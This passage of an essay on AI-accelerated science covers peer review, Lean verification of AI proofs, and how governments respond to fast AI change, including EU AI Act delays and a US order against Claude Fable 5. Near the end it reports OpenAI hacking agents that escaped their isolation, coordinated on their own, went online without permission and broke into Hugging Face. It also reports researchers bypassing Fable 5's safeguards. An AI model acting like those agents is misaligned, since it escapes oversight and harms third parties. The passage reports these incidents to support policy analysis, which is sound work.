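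Later evidence supports the prediction about teams better than the one about individuals. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that between 2010 and 2025 teams kept growing and the topics of papers became more concentrated, but the breadth of established researchers changed less. Scientists do seem to become independent later. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that the share of principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, who were 36 or younger fell from nearly 18 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 2010. Longer training may be the cause, but funding committees that preferred established scientists would produce the same figures.

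In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in the same way as the exhaustion of easy discoveries. It also makes results harder to check, because fewer people can judge each one as experts specialize more narrowly.

### Faster authors, the same referees

Journals rely on peer review, in which other researchers, usually unpaid, judge a manuscript before publication. For most of the twentieth century, this system could grow with the literature because the number of papers rose with the number of scientists, and every new author was also a possible referee. AI writing tools increase the number of papers without adding referees. Researchers who use language models post 36 to 60 per cent more manuscripts, by the estimate mentioned earlier.

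If every manuscript needs three reviews, a researcher who submits two sole-authored manuscripts a year must write six reviews a year to match what their own papers require. If output rises by half, the number becomes nine. Rejections raise it further because authors often send a rejected paper to another journal, where new referees review it from scratch. If each journal accepts a quarter of submissions and authors keep trying, the average paper goes through four rounds and needs twelve reviews.

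In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao compares journals, conferences and the rest of this system to old, narrow streets that were built for walkers and are now clogged with cars. He would rather build something new for AI's output than squeeze it into journals. The company that doubled its programmers' output did something similar when it gave much of the reviewing to software. Scientists can do the same only where software can tell a right result from a wrong one, as it now can in mathematics.

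### From twelve referees to a proof checker

Referees struggled to check long proofs well before AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales announced a project in 2003 to have a computer check the proof, and finished it in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work.

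With AI, this kind of translation takes far less work. In September 2026 Claude put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, The Indian Express reports. (The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more.) Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to do the same. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that in April Buzzard laughed when someone asked whether AI would help.

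Programmers use types to specify what kind of thing a piece of code produces, such as a whole number or a list of names. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is a program that produces something of that type. The proof is valid if the program fits the type. Most of Lean's software translates what a person or an AI has written, including shortcuts, into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the translation of a proof goes wrong, the kernel rejects the result, so trust in the logic depends only on the kernel.

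Lean's kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

Easy translation into Lean also shifts the work of checking from the referee to the author. According to de Moura, Tao now tells people who say they have proved a conjecture to check it in Lean first. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model do this. If the proof has passed in Lean, the referee doesn't need to check it line by line and only has to read the statement and decide whether it matters.

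### What people must still check

A Lean proof establishes a formal statement, but people must still check that it is the statement they meant. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem for "natural numbers". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempted proof. A careless definition that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a proof of a statement nobody meant to prove.

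How much work this takes depends on how many definitions the statement needs. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains definitions that human experts have checked, but it is incomplete. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 extra lines. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions. He thought the proof's success was the best evidence that they were right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

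The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check. Mathlib already contained a one-line formal statement of it, which Alpöge did not write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that the statement was part of. Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", and mathematicians quickly answered all four.

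| Question | What can go wrong | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | A definition is subtly wrong | It uses the statement already in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Only a very large computer can run it | Dozens of people compiled it, and an isolated rebuild gave an identical file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | It proves a neighbouring result or adds assumptions | A comparison tool confirmed the match, and it uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
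| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | A kernel accepts a false proof | Several independent kernels accepted it |

Two of those kernels come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of the others, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

Most AI mathematics comes with less formal verification. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three, because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. None of the three came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts did, but Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity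 conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered a paper's main result, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean" could easily assume that it did.

The Lean code can also be right while the accompanying paper remains unchecked. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but anyone who turns to the paper to learn why the result holds will find an argument that Lean has not certified.

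Press releases can also introduce errors. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, and described the result as part of a Clay prize problem. The official description of the problem accepts a weak form of existence only if it comes with further properties. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on physics and mathematics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved only the weak form. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle that dispute, because both sides can agree that the proof is valid.

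### Certified but not understood

The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that the Riemann proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human yet understood it, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows this gap between checking and understanding. By 21 November his computers had checked all 175,187 files without an error. By the next day his written guide to the proof, which he produced with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of ordinary number theory but proves none of them outright.

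Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding results is most of the work of mathematics. Even with an excellent teacher, people can't understand a subject deeply unless they question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves, which is why mathematics courses assign problems. A whole community must do the same with a new discovery before others can use it. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture. Even if it is valid, most mathematicians have not been able to follow it, so it has had little influence.

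Cohn also argues that understanding matters in practice, because people outside mathematics rarely ask the question whose answer would help them most, and someone who understands the subject has to help them find it. In an example from Nautilus, older MRI scanners needed patients to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers asked how much data a scanner really needed. They found that they could reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements, and the mathematics they developed made scans much shorter.

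### Can solving more problems do harm?

For generations, solving a famous problem was good evidence of new ideas, because nobody could solve one without them. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration arguing that AI has weakened this connection. They wrote that problem-solving was only ever a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies now pursue the proxy as a benchmark. Terence Tao published the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

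In a lecture at Caltech in October, Tao called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compares open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape and are not destinations. Mathematicians who fail to solve a problem still learn where known methods break down, and they often find better questions. If a machine supplies the answer first, fewer people will have a reason to explore.

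Young mathematicians have the most to lose, because supervisors use unsolved problems to train them. Mint reports that a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a result on the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced stronger ones. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated".

The argument is a forecast by people who have spent their lives on the kind of work that AI threatens, and events so far give it mixed support. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). People can therefore build on an AI's result, at least when they can follow it. But hundreds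 of later results arrived, and many are much harder to read. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could expand enormously without any community of people truly understanding it, which would be an extreme case of the burden of knowledge.

Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for "digesting" proofs, which means absorbing and simplifying them and connecting them to the rest of the subject. Cohn points out that the person who polishes a discovery now gets much less credit than the person who made it, even if the polisher understands it better. Nautilus reports that many mathematicians want doctoral students to solve a problem, digest the solution and show that they can explain it. Elisabeth Bumiller writes in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao and others also want stronger oral defences. An oral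 examination tests the student's own understanding, which a written thesis no longer reliably does.

These changes would increase the supply of digestion, but students take years to train. OpenAI released its 722 papers in a day.

### Can AI explain what it finds?

Optimists answer that AI can help with the explaining too. According to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them and got it. The same post asks why OpenAI had not done this itself.

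The Riemann proof is a harder test, and progress has been quick. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Kernels could confirm that the shortened proof was still valid, so people could simplify it without fear of breaking it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that within ten days there was an outline of the central argument in 15 steps, and two accounts in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages.

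AI did much of the work on the long accounts, and no independent person has reviewed them in full. The lack of review matters more than it would for Lean code, because Lean's kernel can't check ordinary prose. An explanation can contain a mistake that the proof does not, and readers who need the explanation are the least able to notice it.

AI also helps people learn. Mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 most often described using AI to find out about techniques from unfamiliar areas, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it applied to his problem. Now AI directs him to the results he needs, and he studies those. This reduces the burden of knowledge by cutting out irrelevant reading.

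Experts still have to learn the material. Someone who read the shorter account of the Riemann proof at five pages a day would need 231 working days, most of a year. Better explanations will shorten that, and Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler. But if Cohn is right that people have to rebuild an argument to understand it, clearer text can save only so much time. Benjamin Jones's theory starts from the same fact, that each person is born knowing little and learns at a limited speed.

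On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. A check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on three outside theorems as assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that Axiom stated those theorems correctly. If AI can build on results that nobody understands, slow human understanding will not necessarily slow discovery in mathematics, but it will limit how well people can choose the next questions and use the answers.

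### Fields without a proof checker

Lean can certify a proof because the proof contains everything that decides whether it is valid. A claim about nature also has to be checked against evidence, which may take a long time to arrive. In the interview *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of the solar system. Copernicus's theory, in which the planets moved around the Sun in circles, made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. Software that scored theories by how well they fitted the data available at the time would have rejected Copernicus's theory, even though it was the better one. Kepler, who later discovered that the orbits are ellipses, had first tried to explain the gaps between the six known planets with the five regular solids. That theory was elegant and came close to the observations, but it was wrong.

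Software can check parts of experimental research much as it checks mathematics. It can look for a sign error in a physics derivation or rerun a statistical analysis. But a trial of whether a drug improves survival over five years takes at least five years, however many drugs AI proposes. Tao said in March 2026 that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless. Scientists can now have thousands of theories about a single problem, but they still have to test them.

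Experimental fields face a problem similar to the mismatched statement when a measurement does not capture what researchers think it does. The dispute over whether science is becoming less disruptive centered on this problem, and there is no equivalent of the Lean kernel to settle it.

Understanding may be less urgent in some of these fields than in mathematics. A proof that nobody can follow adds little beyond the fact that a statement is true, but a drug can save lives before anyone knows why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works in 1971.

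## Can law and government respond in time?

Governments often have to make rules for a discovery that nobody fully understands, much as doctors prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked. Some governments have taken more than a decade to respond, and others a few days. Ogburn measured cultural lag by dating the change, the response and the harm in between, and the same method is just as useful for more recent cases.

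### Where the time went

In October 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford reported making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Some of the DNA came from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg put off a plan to insert the combined DNA into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

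The rules on recombinant DNA came quickly because the scientists who could do the experiments raised the alarm themselves, before anyone was hurt and before companies had much money at stake. Few laboratories had the skill, and most of the American ones depended on NIH funding, so the NIH could set conditions without a vote in Congress. It could also loosen them, and did within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened. But its guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, and the organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda.

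Governments took much longer to protect the ozone layer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and few countries followed. In May 1985 British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987, only 28 months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFC use.

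The Antarctic measurements made the danger much harder to dismiss, though they did not yet prove that CFCs were to blame. Two months before the discovery, countries had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, which gave negotiators a head start. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. The eleven slow years still did lasting harm, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2022, scientists advising the treaty's members expected the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only around 2066.

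The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The proposal did not mention general-purpose models because its drafters expected each AI system to have a specific purpose. ChatGPT, which runs on a general-purpose model, then reached 100 million users in two months. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) reports that negotiators were still disputing how to cover the most powerful of these models in the last weeks of the talks.

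| Case | Start | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | First experiments, October 1972 | US guidelines, June 1976 | 3 years 8 months |
| Ozone | Warning, June 1974 | Treaty signed, September 1987 | 13 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Proposal, April 2021 | First duties due, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
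| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Outcry over Grok, January 2026 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 11 months |
| US order against Claude Fable 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | Order, 12 June 2026 | 3 days |

The lags are counted from different kinds of events, so small differences between them mean little. The AI Act's lag is counted from its proposal, which came after officials had worked on the subject for years. The lag for nudification apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, is counted from the outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Counting instead from 2019, when an early app of this kind called DeepNude appeared, makes the lag seven and a half years.

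Even so, in each of the fast responses, an authority already had power over the few people whose behaviour had to change. The NIH paid the biologists, and the US Commerce Department could write to a single company that controlled the servers its models ran on. The AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, apply to everyone who sells or uses certain systems in 27 countries, and companies needed technical standards before they could comply.

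### What sixteen months is worth

High-risk systems under the AI Act include AI used in hiring, education, biometrics and migration. Their providers must manage risks, meet standards for data quality and assess each system before selling it. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that key technical standards were not ready, so companies could not know how to show compliance.

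In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published the final version on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than the original Act required. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, they begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

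METR estimates that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks that the best public models complete half the time, doubles every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, the time horizon would double about 4.4 times in 16 months, rising about 22-fold from 27 hours to about 590, or 15 working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Chan and colleagues estimate a recent doubling time of about three months and an earlier one of about seven. Over the same period, the three-month figure gives a 40-fold rise and the seven-month figure only a fivefold rise.

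None of these figures measures harm. METR's tasks mostly involve software, while the postponed duties concern uses such as sorting job applications. A program can reject applicants unfairly without being able to work alone for weeks, so that risk need not rise 22-fold. The EU also kept the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission began enforcing them a year later.

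The figure doesn't measure how much protection the duties would have given without usable standards. The NIH's guidelines also came sixteen months after the Asilomar conference, but in the meantime biologists followed the precautions they had agreed on there.

The postponement could have effects well beyond 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the postponed duties take effect can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Rapid progress limits this exemption, because companies that keep replacing the AI inside a product may well trigger the duties, but a cheap system that nobody updates could stay exempt for years.

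### Three days, nineteen days, eleven months

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

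An American agency usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments before it makes a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law lets the Commerce Department skip these steps by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Before it sent one to Anthropic, Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

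The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack Fable 5 had demonstrated. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

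Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, 2026). The nineteen days may have prevented attacks, or they may have achieved nothing while keeping Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it to repair software.

The legal uncertainty is just as serious. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are designed for things that cross a border, but a model such as Fable 5 stays on the company's servers while people elsewhere send it requests. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. The letter also set no standard for other companies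 to follow. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so some people suspected the government of singling it out. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

Ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The framework was due on 1 August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published it by 13 October, and that the organisation Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result licensing that is voluntary "in name only".

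Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of the tests would help people evade them. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) shows that for decades the government published the encryption strength that brought a product under export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies knew whether the rules applied to them without learning how officials would test their products.

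The EU's ban on nudification apps was slower and much more open. Euronews (2026) reported that in early January 2026 Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, some of children. By March both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament wanted a ban. They added it to the Omnibus, which was already before the legislature, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Anyone can read the text and trace how the institutions changed it.

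Enforcement lagged behind the law. On the first day of the EU's ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators that the AI Act required, 15 months after the deadline. One day is too soon to judge a ban, and the Commission did ask Google, Apple and Meta that day how they were keeping such apps off their services.

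The EU also left some legal uncertainty. A company breaks the ban if its system could foreseeably make such images and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Because the EU moved the high-risk deadline nine days before it was due, companies that had prepared on time gained nothing over those that had waited.

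### Patches and vaccines

A society can sometimes protect itself even if its government acts slowly. Chan and colleagues expect the outcome to differ by field, depending on whether AI speeds up defence as much as attack. In computer security, AI might help both sides equally, because both work with code.

An early test came in October 2026. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

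By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

This is encouraging evidence, although it covers only five days. The people who found the flaws were on the defenders' side, and the result could have been much worse if criminals had found them first. AI also sped up only part of the defence. A fix takes skilled work to write once and is then free to copy, but the owner of each website still has to install it. Installation was the slow step, and publishing a fix can make the delay more dangerous, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Some sites shut readers out to gain time.

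The slow steps take much longer in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time.

Faster vaccine design would do little to speed up the response to a pandemic, as the first year of COVID-19 shows. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna and its partners in the US government settled on a vaccine design within about three days. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, about eleven months later. A machine that designed vaccines instantly would have cut the time by about 1 per cent. Meanwhile, if infections double every five days, they rise 64-fold in a month.

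Preparation can shorten the other steps. Moderna could design its vaccine in days only because researchers had spent years developing the method. Governments can pay for spare factory capacity and test general types of vaccine before an outbreak. They can also restrict who gets help with designing a pathogen. The case for early restrictions is stronger here than in computer security, because no later fix works as quickly as a software patch. Chan and colleagues add that a vaccine programme will start too late if AI that can help to make biological weapons arrives before good safeguards against misuse.

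### Rules written in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them when evidence of danger appears. They suggest requiring adequate safeguards before a company can continue development, limiting how much a system's abilities may grow in a given period, and giving data-centre operators a way to pause particular research programs. The ozone negotiations are a good precedent because the general agreement already existed when the alarming measurements came in.

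It is difficult to write a rule that takes effect when an intelligence explosion begins because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to define precisely when one has begun. For example, a rule that took effect when a company's progress had doubled in speed would have applied to Anthropic under some reasonable analyses of METR's data but not under others.

The conditions that trigger a law can also become outdated. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) criticise bills in California and New York whose stricter duties depended partly on how much computing power a company had used to train a model. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will reach the same threshold.

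A trigger also gives power to whoever decides whether it has been met. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. The EU faced a milder version of this problem in the Omnibus, when the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start only after it had confirmed that the standards were ready. The Council and Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates. Fixed dates are more predictable for companies, although the original dates were also fixed and legislators moved them.

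For the narrower problem of bypassed safeguards, Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each bypass method by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the method that led to the June order would score low on the first measure. A scale like this would give officials a standard for acting quickly, but the companies writing it have an interest in a high threshold for government action, so a public body should at least check their scores.

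### Reporting what happens inside companies

Every trigger depends on information that companies hold. Chan and colleagues want companies to report regularly on how far AI has automated their research, and to let outside auditors work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

An incident in 2026 shows why rules that take effect only when a company releases a model are not enough. OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were for internal use, so a review before public release would not have come in time. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either do not cover such internal use properly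 or do not specify what companies must report.

Companies will object that the details could help competitors, as Anthropic did when it removed most of METR's strongest evidence from a public assessment. Confidential reports to a regulator would address much of this concern, but the public would then have to trust the regulator. A harder objection is that officials may not know what to do with the reports. Dickinson and Frazier argue that if governments demand audits without paying for expertise, "paperwork piles up" and nobody understands the risks any better. They compare this to American environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each and have poorly documented benefits.

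The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if doing so can lead to punishment. It concludes that the threshold for a review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer, which is a good argument for making some reporting compulsory. Of the proposals here, compulsory reporting is the easiest to reverse, and it would make most of the others work better.

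### Laws that expire

Dickinson and Frazier would prefer that legislators leave AI mostly to the courts. For laws that do pass, they want three safeguards: a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it; a sunrise clause, which delays the law until the government can enforce it; and a required review of whether the law worked. The Commission's rejected plan for the high-risk duties was in effect a sunrise clause.

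Expiry dates address the worry that a hasty law will outlive its purpose, but they also give opponents of a useful law a regular chance to end it by doing nothing. If workers' compensation laws had needed renewal every few years, employers could have blocked them each time. Dickinson and Frazier themselves doubt that legislators would review expiring laws carefully, because voters reward visible action more.

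Courts can act without a new statute, but they usually do so only after someone has suffered harm. This works much better for an AI system that spreads falsehoods about a person than for one that helps somebody start an epidemic.

Expiry dates make the most sense for emergency powers. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model, and to send that finding to committees in Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after thirty days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The June order lasted only nineteen days, so the time limit would not have shortened it, but Congress would have seen the evidence in the written finding. Requiring ongoing harm goes too far, because it would stop the government from acting on a serious danger before anyone was hurt.

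### Experts with power to change the rules

Legislators can also set the aims and let a specialised body update the details. In the EU's version, described on Verfassungsblog, the Commission can change parts of a law by a "delegated act" without repeating the full legislative process. Parliament's 2023 proposal would have let the Commission add whole new areas to the high-risk list this way. The Omnibus has since given the Commission's AI Office the power to carry out inspections and impose fines in the areas it supervises.

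Delegation weakens democratic control, though either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or take the power back. It also makes the rules less predictable for companies, and it doesn't help when the experts are missing, as in the three countries without regulators.

The Atlantic Council wants the US Commerce Department to be able to restrict an AI model only after a written finding against it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already tests new models. This would separate the people who judge the evidence from those who restrict models. But CAISI is short of money, has no confirmed director and cannot restrict models itself. The arrangement would also bind later presidents only if Congress made it law.

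The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, objects to any regulatory choke point, arguing that a later administration will use it as "a tool of political power". The objection is serious, but the events of June weaken it as a reason to do nothing, because the government already had a choke point and used it without published criteria. A statute could at least require the government to give reasons and allow companies to appeal.

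The ozone treaty shows that delegation can work when members keep some control. It requires expert panels to review the science at least every four years, and it lets a large majority of members tighten the cuts for everyone without negotiating a new treaty. Under the 1987 text, countries were to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 members had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996.
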